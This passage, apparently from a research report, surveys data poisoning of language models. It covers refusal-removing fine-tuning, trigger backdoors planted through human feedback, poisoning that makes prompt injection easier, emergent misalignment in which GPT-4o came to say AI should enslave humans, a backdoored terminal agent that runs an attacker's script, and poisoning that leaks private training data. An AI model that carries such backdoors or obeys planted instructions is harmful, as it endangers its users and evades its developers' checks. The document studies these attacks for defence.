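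The network's articles could also have reached training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to its sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, mostly Russian and Ukrainian. Such links help crawlers find a site but do not themselves add its articles to a corpus. If the articles average 500 tokens, which is a guess, the network's 2024 output would be 1.8 billion tokens, or about 0.016% of an 11-trillion-token corpus. That is well above the lowest rate that shifted brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but filtering and deduplication would remove much of the text. Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could more easily saturate the web in languages with less text.

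The original state media are more likely to influence models than the copies are. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), researchers extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a family of open web corpora used to train language models. Such articles enter a corpus without anyone planting them. The researchers found that Russia's English-language outlets cover world affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine.

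Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, provide the strongest evidence that state media in training data affects a model's answers. In CulturaX, another open corpus, they matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64% of the total, to media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. They then further pretrained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

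The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in a country's main language when its press was less free. Both findings are correlations, and could also result from censorship of ordinary Chinese writing or a developer's own rules. The Llama 2 experiment avoids this problem, but it used a much higher concentration of state media than a full training corpus would contain.

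Chinese state media write mainly for people, so their influence on models counts as bias already in the data, not as poisoning. That influence does show that one-sided political text can shift a model through training. Nobody has shown that the Pravda network's articles have this effect. Doing so would require comparing models trained with and without them.

As a precaution, the developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual open model, removed sites under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network, and filtered the remaining Russian-language text by topic. A chatbot built on the model could still retrieve the removed articles if it were connected to a search engine.

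## Weakened safeguards and the attacks that follow

Poisoning can weaken a model's *security posture*, which is how well it resists later attempts to misuse it, without changing the answers that ordinary users see. Unlike a slanted answer, which affects everyone who reads it, a weakened safeguard does no harm until someone exploits it.

Such an attack has two steps. First, poisoned data makes the model less resistant during training. Then, perhaps months after release, somebody sends a request or plants an instruction that the model would have resisted without the poisoning. This person doesn't have to know whoever poisoned the data, because a model that has lost its refusals will help anyone who asks.

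Attacks that exploit weakened safeguards often work on clean models too. As with planted bias, the damage from poisoning is therefore relative: how much more often the same later attack succeeds on a poisoned model than on a clean one.

Poisoning can weaken safeguards in four ways, which differ in who can complete the attack.

| What poisoning weakens | What happens later | Who completes the attack |
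|---|---|---|
| Refusals in general | The model helps with harmful requests | Any user |
| Refusals when a trigger is present | The model helps with harmful requests that contain the trigger | Someone who knows the trigger |
| Resistance to planted instructions | The model obeys text in a web page or document instead of its user | Whoever wrote that text |
| Safe actions and code | The model runs a harmful command or writes code with a security hole | Someone who plants the trigger, or a victim who supplies it by accident |

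In their survey, Li and colleagues use the term "safety alignment drift" for a general change in what a model refuses, including when it starts refusing harmless requests. They point out that a single attack can both plant a backdoor and cause drift.

### Why refusals can be fragile

A model gets its knowledge and fluency from trillions of tokens of pretraining text, but it learns to refuse during post-training, from far fewer examples. Further fine-tuning can undo this refusal training because the loss is computed only on the new examples. A change that removes every refusal still lowers the loss if it makes the new answers more probable.

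The way models refuse may make this worse. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. If fine-tuning makes it open with agreement instead, it can go on to answer using knowledge that safety training never removed.

### How little fine-tuning it takes

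In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on small sets of harmful requests paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share that received the worst score.

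With ten examples, this share rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama 2. Llama 2 trained on all ten examples as a single batch five times, so five weight updates were enough to undo much of its safety training. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Another set of ten examples, with no harmful content, raised the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0% to 87.3%.

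Fine-tuning also weakened refusals when no one intended an attack. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, the rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful made them less likely to refuse. For Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

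These experiments simulate a customer who controls the whole fine-tuning set. A poisoner who controls only part of one would have a harder time, because clean examples of the behaviour under attack can counteract much of the poison's effect. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples alone, it gave the worst kind of answer to 91.8% of requests, up from 1.8% before fine-tuning. Adding 50 refusals to the harmful examples reduced the rate to 26.4%, and adding 100 reduced it to 23.0%, which is still far above the original rate.

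A trigger lets an attacker get around this conflict. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful answers to requests containing a trigger and 100 refusals of requests without it. Without the trigger, the model gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2% of harmful requests, so it looked nearly as safe as the original. Adding the trigger raised the rate to 63.3%. The refusals would otherwise have diluted the poison, but here they trained the model to refuse when the trigger was absent.

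GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 are old, and the exact figures are a poor guide to current commercial services. Fine-tuning providers have since added checks. However, in the study of 24 open models, GPT-4o still lost most of its refusals after training on a modified version of data that OpenAI had blocked.

### Poisoned human feedback

An attacker who judges answers for a developer has less control than one who writes them. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied how much harm such a judge could do. They simulated an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as better.

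The data came from a public collection of about 42,500 preference judgements on harmlessness. To succeed, the attack must corrupt the reward model, which learns from these judgements to score answers, and the corrupted scores must then change the main model.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Normally, it scored the safer of two answers higher about 75% of the time. After the researchers poisoned 0.5% of the judgements (212 conversations), this fell to 44% for requests with the trigger. Its accuracy on requests without the trigger hardly changed.

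Passing the backdoor on to the main model took about ten times as much poisoned data. In models with 7 and 13 billion weights, the backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% of the judgements, which would be about 2,100. A 3% rate was enough if they trained twice as long or limited the attack to one harmful topic, but the single-topic backdoor worked poorly on others.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the main model produces. If the model almost never writes a harmful answer, training rarely reinforces one, even though the corrupted reward model would score it highly. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, which is that honest annotators often disagree, so the process already has to tolerate many inconsistent labels.

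Rando and Tramèr consider a 5% poisoning rate probably impractical for a real attacker, and even this figure assumes that the same annotator writes the request and judges the answers, that nobody checks the judgements, and that the developer reuses the requests for reinforcement learning. However, a successful backdoor also worked on kinds of harmful request that the attacker had never poisoned. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, since supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not produce it. That conclusion may apply only to their set-up, because Qi and colleagues got a backdoor to work on new requests with supervised fine-tuning alone.

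### Making later prompt injection easier

Refusals protect against harmful requests from users but offer little protection against prompt injection, because the planted instruction may be harmless in itself, such as one to recommend a product. To resist it, the model has to keep to its user's task.

In *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning could weaken this resistance. Each poisoned example contained a user's task and a planted task, and treated an answer to the planted task as correct. They added 100 of these to 1,000 ordinary preference examples, so that about 9% of the combined data was poisoned, and trained four open models on it with DPO. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on clean data alone.

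The later attack used everyday language tasks, such as detecting spam and correcting grammar. The researchers paired each of seven user tasks with each of seven attacker tasks and ran 100 tests of each of the 49 combinations. Under their strict measure, an attack succeeded if the model completed the attacker's task and dropped the user's. The loose measure required only that the model complete the attacker's task. Scores run from 0 to 1 and can be read roughly as success rates.

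| Model | Strict score: clean → poisoned | Loose score: clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.45 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.37 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.71 |
| Gemma, 7 billion weights | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Falcon, 7 billion weights | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.47 |

The strict score for Llama 3 rose by 0.33, for two reasons. The clean version already scored 0.56 on completing the planted task, and in about a third of those cases it also completed the user's task. The poisoned version almost never did both. Roughly 0.15 of the rise therefore comes from the model following more planted instructions, and the other 0.18 comes from cases where it previously did both tasks and now does only the planted one. The second change matters too, because an assistant that does the user's task along with a planted one behaves differently from one that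 drops the user's task.

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the scores also rose for all four models on a second dataset. The models had learned a general tendency to follow the later instruction rather than a response to one trigger phrase, since poisoning Llama 3 with one style of injection also made it more vulnerable to four others. Poisoning with a conventional keyword backdoor had almost no effect on the same tests.

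Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. Llama 3 scored 63.4% on MMLU after clean training and 63.6% after poisoned training, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 76.6% to 75.3%. Each question in these benchmarks contains only one task, so they don't test which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow.

Shao and colleagues found similar effects with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o mini's strict score, for example, rose from 0.40 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.52 to 0.69 on the other. These models are now dated, and the clean versions were already easy to divert. Training a model specifically to resist planted instructions might counteract the poison, much as added refusals did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers didn't test this.

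### When narrow bad examples spread

In all these attacks, the poisoned examples show the behaviour the attacker wants. Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that appears nowhere in the examples. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any mention of the security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks. But it also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of harmless questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After the same fine-tuning, GPT-4.1, a later model, gave them about 50% of the time.

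Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the apparent intention behind the answers. Unlike a teacher who supplies a flawed example, a programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's software resembles other malicious characters in the pretraining text.

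This failure differs from losing refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models fine-tuned to comply with such requests didn't volunteer harmful views. Rao and colleagues similarly saw little change on a benchmark of harmful requests. The people most exposed are ordinary users who ask innocent questions and get dangerous advice. An attacker can make this a two-step attack by adding a trigger. Betley and colleagues found that a model could behave normally until the trigger appeared.

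#### How well the finding has held up

The effect is real, but many models don't show it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, checked whether the two differed significantly, and repeated the experiment with a second random seed. Only two models showed a significant difference with both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Three others showed one with a single seed, and seven showed none.

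Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team chose its eight main questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. The misalignment rate was 20% on those eight questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

A broader test gives an even more varied picture. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training data. If r is how often a model misbehaved before fine-tuning and r′ how often it did afterwards, they scored the change as

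Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that fine-tuning used up. For a model that was deceptive in half of its answers, a Δ of 0.4 would mean a rise to 70%.

The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3, with 14 billion weights, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8, with 27 billion. Size made no clear difference, but none of the models had more than 70 billion weights, so this doesn't contradict the pattern Schreiber and Goldstein found above 200 billion. The two newest models were the least affected. Ministral 3 also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence. The fine-tuning method may have left too much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture unchanged to have its normal effect.

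The insecure code dataset that started this research produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, averaged over these eight models. It did affect discrimination, with a Δ of 0.18, which the original questions did not detect. The research has therefore overstated how common the effect is and overlooked some of its forms.

Claims that the effect is easy to remove also call for caution. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

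Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with stopping training early. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of its coding task before it became misaligned. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because in the model they tracked, coding performance was still improving when misalignment appeared. A victim of poisoning could hardly use this remedy anyway. Schreiber and Goldstein found the safe stopping point by comparing each model with a copy trained on secure code, and someone who doesn't know that a dataset is poisoned has no clean version of it to use for such a comparison.

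Most of these experiments used datasets containing only bad examples, whereas an attacker would normally control only some of the data. Mixing in harmless examples reduces misalignment on standard tests, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some of it can remain hidden and return when a prompt resembles the original bad data. Later fine-tuning on helpful and harmless conversations also left some misalignment hidden in this way. In both cases, the model behaves as if it had a backdoor, although nobody designed one. Clarke and colleagues saw something similar when a model trained on clean data learned to answer in German only for one user.

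### A poisoned command-line agent

The attacks described so far all require access to post-training data. Hu and colleagues asked whether someone who can only publish text on the web could make a finished agent harm its user. Their agents turn requests into terminal commands. The planted command downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files and later delete them.

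The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, an open model family. Each model learned from the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly 500,000 short documents. They trained each poisoned version three times with different random seeds, and one clean model of each size for comparison.

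The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that would occur naturally on one company's computers, so victims would trigger the attack themselves by mentioning their own files.

They also compared two kinds of poison: fake conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command, and ordinary-looking technical documents stating that the command belonged with the trigger. The documents worked much better. With the file-path trigger, they gave the largest model a final success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for the fake conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations could overwrite, while the documents taught what looked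 like a fact, which the clean training did not contradict.

#### What clean post-training did

Post-training had three stages, all using clean data. In the first, the models learned from about 128,500 examples, half of them about terminal commands, plus some 15,000 examples of safe answers. The second stage was DPO on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The third was reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks, which rewarded the models for completing tasks correctly.

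The first stage, fine-tuning, made the backdoor stronger. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's average success rate in the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after fine-tuning. It was 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the model hadn't learned the format of a conversation with an agent, so it often failed to carry out the poisoned behavior. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have seriously underestimated the danger.

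With the rare string, the final rate was only 10.5%. It ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across the three training runs, while the file-path rate ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%.

The trigger may not explain the whole difference, because the two sets of test requests also differed. The file path appeared in requests for help setting up software, where downloading and running a script is common. The rare string appeared in requests for tasks such as checking files and logs, and the researchers had removed any requests that involved downloading or installing. Testing both triggers on the same requests would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger.

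Poisoning did not reduce the models' ability. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% after pretraining, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After post-training, the versions poisoned with documents chose the right first word of a terminal command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They got the whole command exactly right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

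Clean models never produced the planted command, even when a request contained a trigger. After post-training, poisoned models never produced it in response to a standard set of terminal requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of responses to the file and log tasks without the rare string. The researchers report no matching test of software set-up requests with an unrelated file path, so the backdoor might activate on a wider range of set-up requests than they intended.

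#### What 92.7% means

In the main success rates, a request counts as a success if the agent produced the planted command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues also measured how often a single attempt succeeded. That figure was much higher than about 8%, the per-attempt rate that would produce a 92.7% success rate if all requests had the same odds.

| Trigger | Model size (weights) | At least one success in 32 | Single attempt, if all requests were alike | Single attempt, measured |
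|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The calculated rates are too low because some requests produce the command often, while others almost never do. For example, if 93% of requests produced it 55% of the time and the rest never did, a single attempt would succeed 51% of the time. The success rate within 32 attempts would be 93%, because nearly all of the vulnerable requests would produce the command at least once. These figures almost exactly match the measured results for the largest model with the file-path trigger.

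The 50.9% figure is the relevant one for someone making a single request. An attacker who needs to break into only one computer at a large company cares more about the chance of success over repeated attempts, but 32 attempts at the same request are not equivalent to 32 employees making different ones. With the rare string, about nine in ten requests never produced the command, so repeating an unsuitable request many times would probably achieve nothing.

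### Which safeguards recover

Poisoning meant to remove refusals has affected finished models less reliably than other kinds of poisoning. It never worked reliably in the pretraining study that tested four attack aims. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, DPO on clean data deactivated it, probably because DPO trained the same behaviour that the poison had changed.

Hu and colleagues also used DPO on safety data, but this reduced their backdoor's success rate by less than one percentage point. Safety data doesn't cover which command to run when a certain file path appears. Even training on clean examples of terminal commands helps little if the trigger never appears in them. Post-training is therefore more likely to restore refusals than to remove a planted action.

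Many of the strongest results also depend on the attacker having extensive access. Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning sets containing only harmful examples for their main attack, and Shao and colleagues poisoned about 9% of theirs. The Llama and GPT-3.5 experiments needed far fewer poisoned examples, but the attacker still had to get them into a fine-tuning set. A malicious customer or dataset publisher might have that access, but someone who only posts on the web does not.

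Hu and colleagues avoided this assumption, but they needed far more poison. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on other people's websites, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages to get 500,000 poisoned comments into a corpus. An attacker with their own websites might do better. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of requests within 32 attempts, but a single attempt succeeded only 0.07% of the time. This result comes from one training run.

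Safeguards outside the model don't entirely remove the problem. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can also poison filters that developers keep retraining on new examples of attacks.

Attackers also often have easier options than poisoning. Anyone who wants a model without refusals can download an open one and fine-tune it, which is much simpler than poisoning someone else's. Shao and colleagues found that planted instructions diverted even the clean models they tested. Poisoning is most useful to an attacker who wants to turn an agent against its user, because that requires changing the model the victim runs.

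## How poisoning makes a model reveal its training data

An attacker can also use poisoned data to learn about other people's records in a model's training data, such as medical notes or card numbers. Sometimes the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it, and sometimes they want a secret they have never seen. Poisoning helps with both because each example affects how much a model has to learn from the others, even though adding examples to a dataset doesn't let the attacker read the rest of it.

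### Memorisation and the attacks that exploit it

A model memorises a record when it learns details found only in that record. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies, calls this unintended memorisation when the details are irrelevant to the model's task and don't make it more accurate. According to the survey, models memorise text more when it occurs more often in the training data.

Counterfactual memorisation is a way to measure the effect of a single record. It compares a model trained on the record with one trained on the same data without it. In terms of loss, the memorisation of a record x is

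average loss on x without x in training − average loss on x with x in training.

If a model predicts a record about equally well whether or not it trained on that record, nobody can tell from the model's output whether the record was in the training data.

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, a patient's presence in the data from a medical trial may reveal a diagnosis. The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is low. For stronger tests, the attacker trains shadow models on similar data, some with the record and some without it, to learn what loss to expect in each case.

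*Training-data extraction* means getting a model to reproduce records from its training data. An attacker who knows the words that lead up to a secret, such as "Alice's card number is", can ask the model to continue. If the attacker can see the model's probabilities, they can instead calculate the loss for every possible number and first try the most likely ones, which have the lowest loss.

### Why a contradicted record stands out

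*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) introduced poisoning that exposes other people's records. Adding many copies of a target record fails as a membership test, because the model would then memorise the record whether or not the original was in the training data.

The attacker needs to increase the target example's effect on the model. Suppose the target is an ordinary photograph of a ship. The model learns what ships look like from thousands of other photographs, so leaving this one out changes almost nothing. If the attacker adds several copies labelled "frog", the model learns to call that photograph a frog, and only the correctly labelled original, if it is in the training data, counters this. The model can no longer learn the correct label from similar images and has to memorise it individually, so the loss on that label is clearly lower when the original was in the training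 data.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that this can work perfectly against a much simpler classifier, which labels an image by a majority vote of the k most similar training images. With k = 5, the attacker adds four copies of the target image to the training data, two with the right label and two with a wrong one, plus a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. If the target was already in the training data, it and its four copies are the five nearest images, and the right label wins by three votes to two. If it wasn't, the altered copy is the fifth nearest image, and the wrong label wins by three votes to two. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty from the classifier's label for the target whether it was in the training data.

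### The image experiment

Neural networks are less predictable, so the team measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. They chose 250 photographs at random and added 1 to 16 copies of each, all with the same wrong label. They ran a membership test on 128 models, each trained on a random half of the original photographs.

Poisoning with eight copies per target raised the share of members the test detected from 7% to 59%, with a false alarm rate of only 0.1% of non-members in both cases. If 1% of an attacker's candidate records were in the training data, a positive result would be correct about 41% of the time without poisoning and 86% with it.

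One photograph of a ship illustrates the mechanism. Without poisoning, models were at least 99.98% confident that the photograph showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. When 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training data, that confidence fell to at most 2.4% in models that had not trained on the original and to between 0.4% and 28.5% in models that had. The poisoned models nearly always misclassified the photograph, but any confidence above 2.4% indicated that a model had trained on the original.

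Ordinary records lost the most privacy. Among the 5% of photographs that had been hardest to detect, adding four mislabelled copies of a photograph raised the detection rate from 0.1% to 43%. Unusual photographs were already easy to detect, so poisoning made little difference to them. People therefore can't rely on having an ordinary record to protect them if an attacker targets them.

The copies of a target all had to carry the same wrong label. When they carried several different wrong labels, the attack worked worse at low false-alarm rates than no poisoning at all. Poisoning also noticeably reduced the model's accuracy, from 92% to 88%, but this was with all 250 targets attacked at once and up to 4,000 mislabelled images in the data.

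The same method let attackers infer unknown details of records they partly knew. In a dataset of census-style information, adding 16 mislabelled copies of a record raised the share of women an attack correctly identified from 1% to 30%, again with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other details.

An attacker who controls half of the training data doesn't need to target specific examples. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two parties, such as hospitals, that pool their data to train a model. When one party gave all its images the same label, the detection rate for the other party's images rose from 9% to 16%. Cryptographic methods can let hospitals train a model together without seeing each other's records, but they don't prevent this attack, because the dishonest hospital follows the protocol and only mislabels its data.

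### Extracting a number from a language model

Text used for pretraining has no labels to falsify, so Tramèr and colleagues planted false continuations. They trained small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about three million tokens from Wikipedia. The data included a passage of 125 tokens followed by a random six-digit secret number. The attacker knew the passage but not the number, and planted 64 copies of the passage followed by zeros. This taught the model to expect zeros after the passage, which made the true number an exception to the pattern.

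To extract the secret, the attacker ranked all one million possible numbers by the model's loss. The researchers measured success as *exposure*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find a secret. A secret at the top of the ranking has an exposure of about 20 bits, and one at the bottom has zero.

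| What the attacker did | Average exposure | Typical rank implied |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked numbers by the model's loss | 3.1 bits | 117,000 |
| Also compared the loss with shadow models | 7.4 bits | 5,900 |
| Also planted false continuations | 9.2 bits | 1,700 |
| Also chose the passage before the secret | 11.4 bits | 370 |

In the best-known result, poisoning cut the median number of guesses needed to find a secret in the training data from 9,018 to 230, a factor of 39. For this, the attacker must choose the text that comes before the secret as well as plant false continuations of that text. An attacker might control the text by designing the form that people fill in, or by sending a victim a message just before they write down the secret. Planting false continuations alone raised exposure by 1.8 bits, which reduces the number of guesses by a factor of only about 3.5.

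Poisoning helped even when the attacker didn't know the whole passage, as long as they knew more than about eight tokens immediately before the secret. But the models and the corpus were tiny by current standards, and the poison made up 0.3% of the data, so the experiment is a better guide to fine-tuning on a company's private records than to pretraining on the web.

### Exposing a whole category, or a secret still to come

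Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, attacked every member of a category using only similar images from the same source, without knowing any of the training images. They added 1,000 poisoned images to 10,000 clean ones from CIFAR-10 and scored a simple membership test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

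For one common type of image classifier, mislabelled images raised the average AUC from 0.597 to 0.930. A subtler version used correctly labelled images, so a person checking the labels would have found nothing wrong. These images had small changes that made the classifier process them like images of the target category, and they raised the AUC to 0.861.

The subtler version was less dangerous than its AUC suggests. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected only 1.7% of members, compared with 1.1% before poisoning and 7.4% with mislabelled images. It also depended on the victim leaving a publicly known part of the classifier unchanged. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned that part as well, the altered images had almost no effect.

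In *Teach LLMs to Phish*, Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) brought the idea closer to how companies use language models. In their "neural phishing" attack, the attacker plants text that prepares a model to memorise sensitive details it later learns from users' data. They extracted secrets such as credit card numbers in at least 10% of attempts and sometimes in 50%. Even 10% is a serious leak, because blind guessing would almost never produce a full card number.

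### Base models with altered weights

Two other attacks, both published in 2024 under the title *Privacy Backdoors*, tamper with a model's weights instead of poisoning its training data. The attacker publishes a base model with the altered weights, and a victim fine-tunes it on unpoisoned private data.

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made language models memorise a set of target records before the models were published. When a victim fine-tunes such a model, its memory of a record strengthens if the record is in the victim's data and fades if it isn't. This difference lets the attacker detect which records the victim used, which adding copies of the targets to the victim's own training data would not do. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the attack raised detection of records containing personal details from 4.9% to 87.4% in a model with 125 million weights. The attacker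 must already have the candidate records, and detection was easier because each one used in fine-tuning appeared ten times in the data.

The effect also depended on how the victim fine-tuned the model. Detection rose from 2.0% to 32.6% with LoRA, but only from 1.6% to 4.9% with a version of LoRA that stores the model at very low numerical precision.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, went further and recovered the fine-tuning examples themselves. They altered a model's weights to create "data traps", parts of the network that respond to very few inputs. When a private example activates a trap, the training update writes a copy of the example into the weights and switches the trap off, so later updates don't overwrite the copy. They reconstructed dozens of examples this way from large image and text classifiers. For these models, the attacker must read the fine-tuned weights.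 An attacker who can only query the model can use a simpler trap to determine with certainty whether one chosen record was in the fine-tuning data.

### Loss Landscape Poisoning

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) applied the principle of the contradicted record to secrets in much larger language models. The attacker has to know the record's format and the text leading up to the secret, such as whose social security number it is, but not the number itself. Not needing the secret is less new than the paper suggests, because the attacker in the 2022 text experiment didn't know the six digits either.

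The attack uses decoys, which are copies of the record with random numbers in place of the secret. It tries to raise the model's loss on the decoys while the victim's ordinary training lowers the loss on the true record. Without this, the model might learn only that nine digits belong in that position and spread its probability over many numbers. If the alternatives all have a high loss, the easiest way to predict the true record is to memorise its number.

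In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker can change the training objective to directly raise the loss on decoys. The attack is harder when the attacker controls only the data, because normal training makes every example more probable, including decoys. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore constructed examples that make the decoys less probable as a side effect of normal training. To construct them, the attacker needs a stand-in model with the same architecture as the victim's.

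They tested nine models with between 82 million and 13 billion weights, each with 100 secrets in its training data. The table shows how many of these secrets the model would produce with a probability above 50% when given the right context.

| Setting | Share of secrets, across nine models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no poison | 0–1% |
| Attacker controls the training objective | 99–100% |
| Attacker supplies data only | 54–100% |
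| Federated training, no poison | 0–7% |
| Federated training, one attacker among ten participants | 83–100% |

For attacks that change only the training data, the paper reports up to 86% leakage from language models. That figure doesn't match its detailed results, in which leakage was 98% to 100% for the three Llama models and 54% to 76% for the six smaller models. It may be the average across all nine models, which is 86% if a secret counts as leaked when the model has more than a 30% chance of producing it. At that threshold, an attacker who asked three times would have at least a 66% chance of seeing the secret.

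The attack needed the right amount of poison. In a test on one nine-digit number, 100 crafted examples raised its probability from 0.003 to 0.44. Fifty examples had little effect, and 500 or more weakened the attack. If the Llama experiments also used 100 examples for each of 100 secrets, about a sixth of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which is more than an outsider could easily supply.

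The set-up also encouraged memorisation, because the models were trained on the same data 20 times. Even the clean model gave the nine-digit number a probability of 0.003, compared with one in a billion for a blind guess. Far fewer passes through the data would probably leave less memorisation for the poison to amplify.

#### The federated test

In federated learning, several participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the updated weights to a server, which averages them. This lets organisations train a model together without sharing their confidential records. In the test, ten participants, each with 10,000 examples, trained a model over 80 rounds. One was malicious and wanted secrets held by the others.

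That participant leaked 83% to 100% of the secrets through the shared model. It controlled its own training and could raise the loss on decoys directly, which made this attack stronger than the version limited to data. Some defences that reduce the influence of unusual updates failed to exclude the attacker. Another defence, which compares the direction of each participant's update with the others, caught the attacker in a test on a small GPT-2 model without rejecting any honest participant.

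### What differential privacy guarantees

Poisoning increases leakage by increasing the influence of a single record, and differential privacy is a mathematical limit on exactly that influence. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

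The probabilities come from randomness in the training. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. The number δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit, often around one in a million.

Suppose S contains all the models for which a membership test would report that a record was present. The inequality then says

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

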